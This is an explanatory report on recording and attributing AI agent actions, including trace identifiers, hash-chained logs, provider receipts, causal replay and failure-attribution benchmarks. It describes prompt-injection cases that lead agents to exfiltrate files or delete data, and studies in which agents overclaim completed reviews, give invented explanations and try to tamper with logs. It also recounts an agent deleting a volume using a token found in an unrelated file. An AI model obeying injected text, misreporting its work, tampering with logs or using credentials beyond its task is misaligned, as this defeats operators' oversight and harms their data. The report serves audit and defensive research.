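It is easy to forget to record which credential was used for each request. In the PocketOS case, that record would have shown that a token created for managing web domains was used to delete a volume. When several agents and a script have access to a volume that goes missing, the record would also help an engineer work out which of them deleted it, but only if each has its own token.

Nobody knows when a call happens how its result will be used later, so it is simplest for later records to point back to the record of the call. If the agent has a long-term memory, that use may come weeks later. After several deletions that returned "success", an agent might save a note that deleting volumes is safe, and another run might rely on it. If the note doesn't link to those replies, nobody can see how weak the evidence for it was. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),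 a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, found that the memory systems it reviewed had at best partial support for checking a memory against its evidence.

The record can also include the agent's stated reason for the call, but the model generated that text and may have acted on something it did not mention. The survey distinguishes links that software recorded as they happened, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared, and treats the declared ones as the weakest. A reason written before the deletion is still probably more useful than the explanation that PocketOS's founder got from his agent afterwards.

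Standard names for these items make it easier to combine records from different software. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, provides many of them in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is a record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool run. The fields include `gen_ai.agent.version` for the agent, `gen_ai.request.model` for the model and, in OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` for the arguments. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already sets many of the fields itself.

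The conventions are still in "Development" status, and Greptime (2026) lists changes to them in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. TinyFish points out that the fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act or under what limits, which is a bigger problem for attribution. An operator would probably have to add its own fields for the credential and the approval.

### Joining records that different companies hold

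The last line of the sample record is an identifier that the operator sends along with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines its format, called `traceparent`. The string consists of a version number, an ID for the whole trace, an ID for the individual request and a set of flags. In the storage example, it would work like this:

1. The operator's software generates a random trace ID for the task and a request ID for the deletion. It saves both and sends them with the call.
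2. The storage service saves them with its own record of the deletion.
3. The service asks its disk supplier to remove a snapshot. It sends the same trace ID with a new request ID.
4. The supplier saves these with its record of the removal.

Anyone who can read all the records can then search for the trace ID and use the request IDs to work out which request led to which.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries the same string in a part of the request called `_meta`, under a name the protocol has now fixed. The name has to be agreed so that the receiving software knows where to look. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, describes how the link breaks if one side writes `_meta.traceparent` and the other reads `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Support in ordinary software is also fairly new. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation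 of a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the official MCP package passes the identifier on automatically. With version 1, the toolkit has to modify the package's internal code to read the identifier on the server's side, and it does so only for servers that run in the same process as the agent.

A service that receives a `traceparent` is supposed to pass it on, but the specification says it may start a new trace instead. It might do this for privacy, because companies further down the chain can use a shared ID to connect requests from the same customer. The service must start a new trace if it cannot read the `traceparent` it received.

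After such a break, the operator's records and the service's records each look complete, but nothing connects them. An investigator can still try to match them by time and volume identifier, which should work for the deletion of the test volume because both companies recorded it within seconds of each other. Matching the removal of a snapshot two days later would be much harder, because the supplier's record may contain only the snapshot's own identifier, among thousands of other removals that night. The service can also cause this break by accident if it queues the removal without saving the trace ID with the job.

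Even an intact identifier is of no use if one of the companies kept no record. Busy services often record only a sample of their requests because recording them all would cost too much. If the operator, the service and the supplier each kept a random 1 in 100, all three would have a record of only 1 request in a million. The last part of the `traceparent` contains a flag indicating whether the caller may have recorded the request. If the service and the supplier follow the operator's choice, all three have a record of the same 1 request in 100. That is enough for studying slow responses, but a deletion happens once, so the companies should record every destructive call.

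The trace ID lets the operator ask exactly what the service did under that identifier, but it gives the operator no right to read the service's records. W3C warns that an attacker can reuse an existing trace ID to make monitoring data unusable, so the ID doesn't prove who sent a request either. Showing that nobody altered the records afterwards requires other techniques, such as signatures and hash chains.

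### Telling a service which agent called

A trace ID identifies a task and a token carries permissions, but neither shows whether the caller was an AI agent. Railway's server could have received the same deletion request, with the same token, from a person, a deployment script or an agent.

Chan's post *Visibility into AI Agents*, which summarises a paper for a 2024 conference, proposes agent identifiers to fill this gap. In its main example, an agent makes a payment, and the company that runs the agent sends the bank the agent's ID. The ID can come with further information, such as whether the agent meets certain security standards. The bank can then take extra precautions or refuse the payment. A storage service could similarly carry out deletions from scripts immediately but hold those from agents for 48 hours.

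The company that runs an agent can attach the identifier because it sees all the agent's inputs and outputs. People who run agents on their own computers may not bother, and somebody with bad intentions won't. Chan suggests that services could require a digital signature that uniquely identifies the agent. This would stop an agent from impersonating another agent, but not from pretending to be an ordinary script, unless the service required signatures from scripts too. The PocketOS agent used `curl`, which would not have added an identifier unless someone had set it up to.

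Identifiers would also let a service refuse every agent that did not come from an approved company, and Chan warns that users might then have to use agents that don't serve their interests.

### Where to put the recorder

An operator can record an agent's actions at several points between the model and the outside world.

| Position | What it records well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The instruction, the model's output and the choice of tool | What a script or command does once it has started |
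| At a gateway that passes calls from the agent to its tools | The exact request and reply, the credential and any approval | Calls that take another route, and the reason for a call |
| In the operating system | The programs that the agent starts, the files they open and their network connections | The purpose of these actions |

A gateway is the natural place to add trace and agent identifiers, since one program can add them for every tool. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes MCP as a layer where developers could standardise provenance data and audit records. But a gateway for MCP calls would not have recorded the PocketOS deletion, because the agent made that request from a terminal. The operator would also have had to block every network connection that bypassed the gateway.

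For coding agents, which can run almost any command, it makes sense to combine positions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record both the model's messages and the resulting actions from outside the agent's own code. They use eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the core of an operating system. One such program reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, where they are still readable. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. AgentSight then links messages to actions in these ways:

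- *Ancestry:* the agent, or a program that the agent started, performed the action.
- *Timing:* the action followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Content:* a file name, web address or command from the response also appears in the action.

In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to send a system file, `/etc/passwd`, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged events and correctly identified an attack. One success doesn't show how many attacks the system would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

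AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of only 2.9%. Claude Code took 3.4% longer to explore a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project. Each task's figure compares three runs with AgentSight to three without it. The 4.9% amounts to only 1.1 seconds, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could explain. Zheng and colleagues consider their approach more efficient than a proxy (a type of gateway), but they did not measure one.

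They also overstate what the links prove when they write that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships". An action that follows a response by a fifth of a second may come from a program the agent started much earlier. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations because one step can follow another without depending on it.

Nobody knows how much of an agent's activity any of these systems captures. The survey found no agreed definition of completeness, and completeness is hard to measure because missed events leave no record to count. The practical solution is to compare the recorder with a test system that records everything. For the storage service, only the provider could build such a system. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue evaluates the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs to external changes and recovery. The survey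 covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed a relevant benchmark, but the gap seems real.

In the storage example, all these recorders would produce nearly the same result. They run on the operator's side, so they can capture the request and the reply but not the removal of the backups.

### Labels that follow the data

A list of tool calls can look harmless even when the agent was following an attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent issues in a software project and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords, send it to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has permission for all of this, so every call in the log looks legitimate. To detect the problem, the record has to show that the instruction to delete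 came from the issue, not the developer.

One way to do this is to attach labels to data and carry them through the run. A simple scheme gives each input an integrity of 1 if it comes from a trusted source and 0 if it does not. It also gives each input a confidentiality of 1 if it is private and 0 if it is public. When the agent produces something from several inputs, the scheme applies these rules:

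integrity(output) = lowest integrity of any input

confidentiality(output) = highest confidentiality of any input

Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. It might refuse to delete anything if integrity is 0, or to send data to an outside address if confidentiality is 1. Either rule would have interrupted the attack. The agent could still summarise the issue, because the policy restricts only what untrusted text can influence.

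Wang and colleagues describe several systems of this type. Fides enforces integrity and confidentiality labels while the agent runs. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the outside data that the plan processes, so the data has less influence over what the agent does next. Agent-Sentry traces the source of each argument in a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint works on recorded runs and is designed to follow influence through summaries and memories, which no longer contain the original words. Of these, only CaMeL had passed peer review when the survey appeared.

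Labels would not have prevented the loss in the storage example. The instruction came from the operator, the volume identifier was correct and the documentation came from the provider, so every input would have had an integrity of 1. The labels record where information came from, but trusted information can still be incomplete.

### When everything depends on everything

These methods all reveal little about which earlier results influenced a step, because a language model receives its whole context at each step, usually including the instruction and all the earlier results. If an agent takes 50 steps and each receives the results of all the earlier ones, the graph contains 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 `used` statements about results alone. These statements are accurate, but an investigator tracing back from the last step will reach every earlier one.

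Labels have the same problem. Once an agent has read one untrusted web page, the rules above give everything it produces an integrity of 0. The operator then has to either block all further deletions, relabel outputs by hand, or weaken the policy.

PROV accounts for part of this difficulty by recording derivation in a separate statement, `wasDerivedFrom`. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV leaves it to the person who keeps the record to decide when `wasDerivedFrom` applies.

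Software can record what an agent received, but according to Wang and colleagues, finding out what the agent depended on requires an experiment, such as removing one input and running the step again. More detailed logging would not remove that need, so they recommend recording whole steps rather than individual words and using the resources saved to make runs replayable. Testing every input to the last of the 50 steps would take at least 49 replays, and more in practice because agents don't behave the same way every time.

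Some dependencies are much easier to trace. The identifier `vol-test-7` is an exact string, so a program can search the earlier results for it and will probably find it in a list of volumes. The same search works for email addresses, file paths and tokens. It could have traced the PocketOS agent's token to the unrelated file where the agent found it. It can't trace the decision to delete something in the first place, because that decision has no exact string to search for.

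Developers can also design an agent so that fewer dependencies are possible. If one model call summarises a web page and a separate call, which never sees the page or the summary, chooses which volume to delete, the page cannot have influenced the choice. Separating the calls makes the graph smaller and more informative, but it rules out tasks where the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads.

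Even with unlimited replays, people may disagree about the correct graph, including whether a passage counts as a dependency if the agent would have acted the same way without it, or whether an observation triggered a step the agent had already planned. A score based on one "correct" graph therefore partly measures how well the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any of several defensible graphs, scoring each link by how many annotators marked it, or keeping only the links needed to explain the result. The last option has a serious drawback for attribution because, if either of two causes would have been enough on its own, the smallest sufficient graph leaves one of them out.

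### What privacy and cost leave out

A complete trace may contain customers' personal data, confidential documents and any passwords that a tool returned, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. OpenTelemetry therefore makes recording instructions and messages optional, and software that follows its conventions omits them by default. With this default, the operator of the storage agent might have a record of the deletion but not of the task, and could not show whether the task included the deletion.

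Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without the inputs and outputs. This would be reasonable for a weather service, but for a deletion tool it would leave out which volume the agent deleted. A better compromise would be to keep the arguments of every call that changes data and fewer details of calls that only read it, although an investigator may then be unable to trace a bad argument back to the page it came from.

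The amount of storage needed depends heavily on how the operator saves the messages. Suppose that each of an agent's 50 steps adds 1,000 words to its context. If the operator saves the full context at every step, it stores 1,275,000 words, but if it saves each addition once and refers back to it, it stores 50,000. Greptime also reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that people found them hard to search.

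Operators often delete detailed logs after a few weeks to limit cost and privacy risk. In the storage example, the loss might go unnoticed for several months without weekly tests. The sample record above is less than a kilobyte, so an operator could keep records like it for years, even while deleting the full conversations after a month.

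## Whether the record can be trusted and is enough

An operator who records every tool call may still be unable to settle a dispute if the record lacks one important detail or if somebody could have changed it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an auditor needs from a record to reach a defensible verdict.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the verdict as

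V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action in question, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How it could fail in the storage example |
|---|---|---|
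| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in usable detail | The log shows a deletion but not which volume |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, including retries, refusals and approvals | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rule | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the user to whatever carried out the action | The log stops at the storage service and omits its disk supplier |
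| Evidence integrity | Whether anybody could have changed the record unnoticed | The log is an ordinary file that any engineer can edit |

An operator's log can fail the first condition even if it contains every argument the agent sent. Nian and colleagues assess whether a record contains the fields needed to reconstruct an action's "externally meaningful effect". For the deletion, those fields include the list of what the service destroyed, which the operator's log lacks.

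The proposition for the third condition is that a rule is undecidable from a record if any field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the record contains.

Suppose an operator requires a person to approve every volume deletion before it happens. Checking this rule requires knowing which volume was deleted and when, as well as who approved the deletion, for which volume, and when. If the log lacks only the time of the approval, it would be identical whether a manager approved the deletion a minute before the call or the next morning. More entries about other calls would not show whether the rule was followed.

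Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from their definition, which counts a rule as decidable only if the relevant entries together contain all its required fields. The definition is also slightly too strict. If the log shows that another agent approved the deletion, the operator's rule was broken no matter when the approval came, but the definition still makes the case undecidable if the time is missing. Still, an operator should write its rules before deciding what to log, because nobody can later recover a field that left no trace.

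It also matters who recorded the approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each external email through an authorisation server. One email broke the policy because the server's complete log contained no approval for it, even though the agent's chat window had logged a confirmation. For another email, the server had lost the relevant hour of its log, so the correct verdict was "undecidable" rather than a violation.

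### How practical are such records?

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools their own group built. One, a scanner called Agent Audit, examines code without running it. In six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

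These are security flaws. Projects that have them plausibly keep poor records too, but this hasn't been tested. The count may also be too high. When a later version of the scanner was run on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

Better records seem to take little extra time to produce. A program called Aegis holds each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It saves the arguments, the result and the decision in a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which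 agent made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it.

The third tool, implicit execution tracing, is for cases where the logs are missing. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote each passage of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words).

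In a test that removed all agent identifiers, the method scored much lower, at 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods scored at most 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the score is stricter than a count of correct guesses. The other methods' very low scores suggest that it is. The operator also has to install the tracing before the agents write anything, and because it attributes text rather than actions, it would be little help in working out which agent deleted a volume.

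Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these tools separately and never took a single incident all the way to a verdict.

### Hash chains and signatures

The simplest way to protect a log is to make it append-only, so the software accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. This restricts only people who have to go through that software. An administrator with access to the disk may be able to edit the file directly.

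A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, and finding different data with that hash is practically impossible. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose the agent in the storage example lists the volumes, deletes `vol-test-7` and receives the reply "success". Later, somebody edits the second entry to name `vol-test-9`. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and compares it with the stored hashes. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

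| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List volumes | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. Delete `vol-test-9` (originally `vol-test-7`) | c803 | 91be |
| 3. Reply: success | 7a6e | 5d72 |

The second hash no longer matches because the entry changed, and the third no longer matches because it depends on the second.

However, an editor who can write to the whole file can replace c803 and 7a6e with recalculated values, and the chain will verify again. Removing the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The operator can prevent both by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the company. *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes this precaution in its design. If an outsider holds 7a6e, the operator can't present a chain that ends in 5d72 as the original.

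A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log. The signer signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot sign a rewritten chain, but the operator can, so a signature does not replace the outside copy. If the operator signs November's log in December, the signature also cannot reveal changes made to the log before then.

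### A genuine log can still be wrong

Hash chains and signatures can show that nobody changed a log after a certain point, but they can't show that it was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

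Gaps also occur without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent, the saved record lacked some of the model's tool calls. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected the whole reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed each of 115 records in one place and gave altered and unaltered copies to different readers. The AI model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones.

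Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers used a separate process, which the agent's software could not write to, to record the traffic between that software and the model, and the programs and file changes on the machine. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly, so even the operator could not have rewritten that record unnoticed. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

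Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit. If an agent could break a rule and leave the action out of its log without changing any independent record, the evidence would be the same whether or not it broke the rule. No reliable auditor could then conclude that the agent always followed the rule, even if the log were signed. Disproving that claim is much easier, since one authenticated violation is enough.

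*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an investigation published in August found that agents had tried to tamper with logs.

In the storage example, a second record on the operator's side would still miss the removal of the backups.

### The agent's own account

An investigator can also ask the agent what it did and why, as PocketOS's founder did after the deletion. The investigator can check the agent's account of its actions against a log, but an ordinary log contains no independent record of the agent's reasons.

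A model generates an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its earlier output. It can use the conversation to construct a likely reason for an agent to have acted as it did. Another model given the same conversation might write much the same explanation.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its behaviour by causing the behaviour themselves, because they then know the real reason for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer before it wrote any reasoning. The model sometimes made up facts that supported that answer.

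*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar test. The researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning, such as a concern about how pseudoscientists use Einstein's name. If the model left Einstein out of its answer, they asked it why. A truthful explanation would have mentioned the concern, but models tended to invent another reason or give a vague one.

Other researchers have claimed that models can detect their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of evidence for this. The first is that models predicted labels researchers had derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well. The second is that models detected when researchers altered their internal activity, but four open-weight models often reported such an alteration when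 only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, and note that people also make up explanations for their own behaviour.

This weakness may not be permanent. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tracked a 32-billion-parameter model as it learned to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Between two stages of training, its score for reporting those preferences accurately rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report them. Its decisions were already good at the earlier stage, so an investigator could not have inferred from good decisions that its explanations were reliable. Developers don't publish enough to establish whether their own models' explanations are reliable. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer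 reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

Agents' accounts of their actions are also unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve different models to review sets of files, and counted a file as read if even one distinctive line reached the model. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The false reports of success in LIMBO are similar.

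Even an honest agent's summary leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, even though the departures are what interest an investigator most.

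An agent's account is best treated as a source of leads. If an agent says it never opened the documentation, the investigator can check the log. If it says it deleted a volume because it assumed the volume was empty, the investigator has a hypothesis to test.

### Receipts from the provider

A receipt is a provider's signed statement of what it did in response to a call. In the storage example, the receipt could contain information that neither the agent nor the operator has.

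| | Agent's explanation | Operator's log | Provider's signed receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The model, when someone asks | The operator's software, during the run | The storage service, after the deletion |
| What it would show | The agent deleted an unneeded test volume | The exact request and the reply "success" | The loss of the backups, if the service lists effects |
| Main weakness | The model may invent reasons or actions | The operator controls it and can't see inside the service | The service may be mistaken, or have a reason to leave things out |

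In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software, rather than the provider, signs a receipt for each call. Checking the model's output against these receipts catches errors such as reporting five search results when there were three, or mentioning a call that was never made. But the operator controls the software that signs them, so the receipts are equivalent to a well-organised operator's log.

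Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the called service signs the receipt:

1. The agent's access token includes a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner, who in the storage example is the operator.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the status, and hashes of the request and reply.
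3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. The owner finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent cannot forge a receipt because it never has the service's signing key. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to the public log.

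But a basic Sello receipt would not have revealed the loss of the backups. It would have proved that the service received a request to delete `vol-test-7` and answered "success", which the operator already knew. Sello does allow a service to add fields of its own, and a useful receipt would need some:

```
request:      delete_volume, volume_id = vol-test-7
trace:        00-7c1e5a0942d84b6f9e30b8a1c5d2f647-a3f09b62d17e48c5-01
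deleted:      vol-test-7; all backups of production-db
scheduled:    nothing further
not covered:  snapshots held by the disk supplier
signed by:    storage service, key 12
```

This receipt would arrive too late to prevent the deletion, but the production database would still be intact. If the operator's software compared the `deleted` line with the task, it could make a new backup within minutes.

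The service should generate that line from the system that removed the data, because a program that copies the documentation into a receipt would repeat the documentation's mistake. If a clean-up job removes something two days later, the service should issue another receipt with the same trace ID. Without the `not covered` line, a customer might assume that nothing happened at the disk supplier because the receipt doesn't mention it.

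The operator also needs a way to notice missing receipts. Figuera points out that a log could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others, and each returned receipt would still pass every check. The operator can look for requests without receipts among the calls it has logged itself. It should also look for receipts without requests, since these might mean that somebody else is using its token. This comparison won't reveal a false receipt from a dishonest service, though the signature would stop the service from later denying that it had issued the receipt.

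A provider might not want to issue receipts, partly because a signed admission that it destroyed a customer's only backups would help the customer sue. Detailed receipts might also reveal how the service works internally. Signing a receipt is easy, but tracking every effect through several internal systems could take a lot of work, and some providers may not know all the effects. Figuera says that his protocol has no adoption and that services currently have no reason to take part.

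He suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or that customers could pay more for such services. Regulation looks unlikely to be enough soon. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but this applies only from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products. As Zhao and colleagues note, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The article also covers the AI system, so it probably wouldn't require an ordinary storage service to sign anything.

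A large customer could make more progress by asking for receipts in its contract, starting with deletions, where receipts are most valuable and calls are few.

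## Testing which step or component caused the harm

The operator in the storage example could use a receipt that lists the destroyed backups to identify which call did the damage. The receipt would not show which of the agent's earlier steps led to that call, or how much the loss also depended on where the service kept the backups and on the lack of a copy elsewhere. Answering those questions requires working out what would have happened if something had been different. A log doesn't record that, so an investigator needs either an experiment or a model of how the events depend on each other.

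### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of some variables in terms of others. The variables without an equation are background conditions. A small model of the storage example needs four variables, each either 0 or 1:

- D is 1 if the agent deletes the test volume.
- B is 1 if the service keeps the production backups on that volume.
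- N is 1 if the operator has no separate copy.
- L is 1 if the operator loses its backups.

The equation for the loss is

L = D × B × N

D also has an equation, since the agent's choice depends on its instruction, the documentation and some randomness in the model's output.

To test whether the deletion mattered, the investigator sets D to 0 and recalculates L. This intervention, written do(D = 0), overrides the equation for D and leaves the other equations unchanged. Looking up cases where D happened to be 0 can give a different answer, because those cases may differ in other ways. For example, operators that rarely let agents delete anything may also keep separate copies, so their low losses would overstate how much avoiding deletions helps.

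A question about one particular incident needs an extra first step, which is to work out the background conditions from what happened. The investigator then intervenes and recalculates. Here L was 1, so B and N must both have been 1. Setting any one of D, B or N to 0 makes L 0. This is easy only because the example supplies the equation for L, which in a real service is inside software the operator can't inspect.

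### Redrawing one step at a time

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls `issue_refund` and writes a confirmation. The call moves the money, but it follows almost automatically from the preceding decision. A developer who wants to prevent similar refunds has to change how the agent reacts to the message.

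To find the deciding step, Shah treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's model samples an action from a distribution that depends on everything in its context, and the environment returns a result. A user-supplied function scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. The software can intervene in five ways: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from some step onwards.

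The basic test redraws one step:

1. Keep every earlier step as it happened.
2. Have the model choose this step again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, choosing all later steps afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

In the third item, redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The table shows invented results for the storage agent, assuming for now that every rerun reveals whether the backups survived.

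| Redrawn step | Reruns that lose the backups | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the volumes | 60% | 40 points |
| 2. Read the documentation | 60% | 40 points |
| 3. Plan to delete `vol-test-7` | 60% | 40 points |
| 4. Send the deletion call | 100% | 0 |
| 5. Close the task | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing either of the first two steps has an effect only because it gives the agent another chance at step 3. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here that is step 3, the last step where redrawing could still save the backups.

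The rule needs a fair number of reruns. If 20 reruns from step 4 all ended in a loss, the 95% interval for the true loss rate would still extend down to 84%, so the test could easily miss a step where rerunning avoids the loss one time in ten.

A more serious problem is that the rule identifies no cause if the agent would make the same choice every time. Deleting an unneeded test volume was reasonable given the documentation, so a good agent might well do it in 100 reruns out of 100, and every effect would then be zero. This may be common. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which rerunning without guidance repaired only 6.9%. In such cases the investigator should use one of the other interventions. If the agent stops deleting the volume once the documentation mentions the backups, the missing sentence affected the outcome, even though redrawing a step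 did not.

Shah tested the method on synthetic models with a known answer. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the method picked that step and found no significant effect after it. This is a sensible but easy check. The demonstrations with agents used mock tools that always behave the same way, and Shah states that real tools with side effects are out of scope.

The agent's side of the replay is also inexact. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even with randomness turned off, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A model run locally with a fixed random seed, processing one request at a time, reproduced them exactly.

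### Reading the log without rerunning anything

Most automated methods avoid these difficulties by giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it which step was at fault. The standard test for this is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues created in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents working on research and web tasks. The 126 short runs average 8.7 steps, and the 58 long ones average 51.6 steps. In each run, experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

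The first results were poor. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that went through the log step by step found the exact step in 17.8% of short runs and 6.9% of long ones, while random guessing found it in 19.1% and 4.2%. Averaged over all runs, both found it about 14% of the time.

Accuracy has since more than tripled. In October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 52.7% over all 184 runs, one of the best published figures for the whole benchmark. Others report the two groups separately. Liao and colleagues trace how errors spread from step to step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activity. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often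 lacks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked frontier models.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting, 2025 | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, best model for each group | 53.2% | 24.1% |
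| Zheng, Wu and colleagues, best model for each group | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last row suggests that a strong model with a plain prompt now does about as well as the elaborate methods. But judging from the percentages, this test used only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so 39.3% is 11 correct answers out of 28.

Small differences between these figures mean little because the conditions vary so much. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported 52.0% on the short runs for its method, CHIEF. Liao and colleagues, who exclude results that used the correct answer, list CHIEF at 45.6%, and Jin and colleagues got 39.8% when they ran it with a different model. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported a method that beat the most accurate of ten earlier methods by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points in each of four tests, using 66% to 90% fewer tokens, but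 the ten did not include DeFA.

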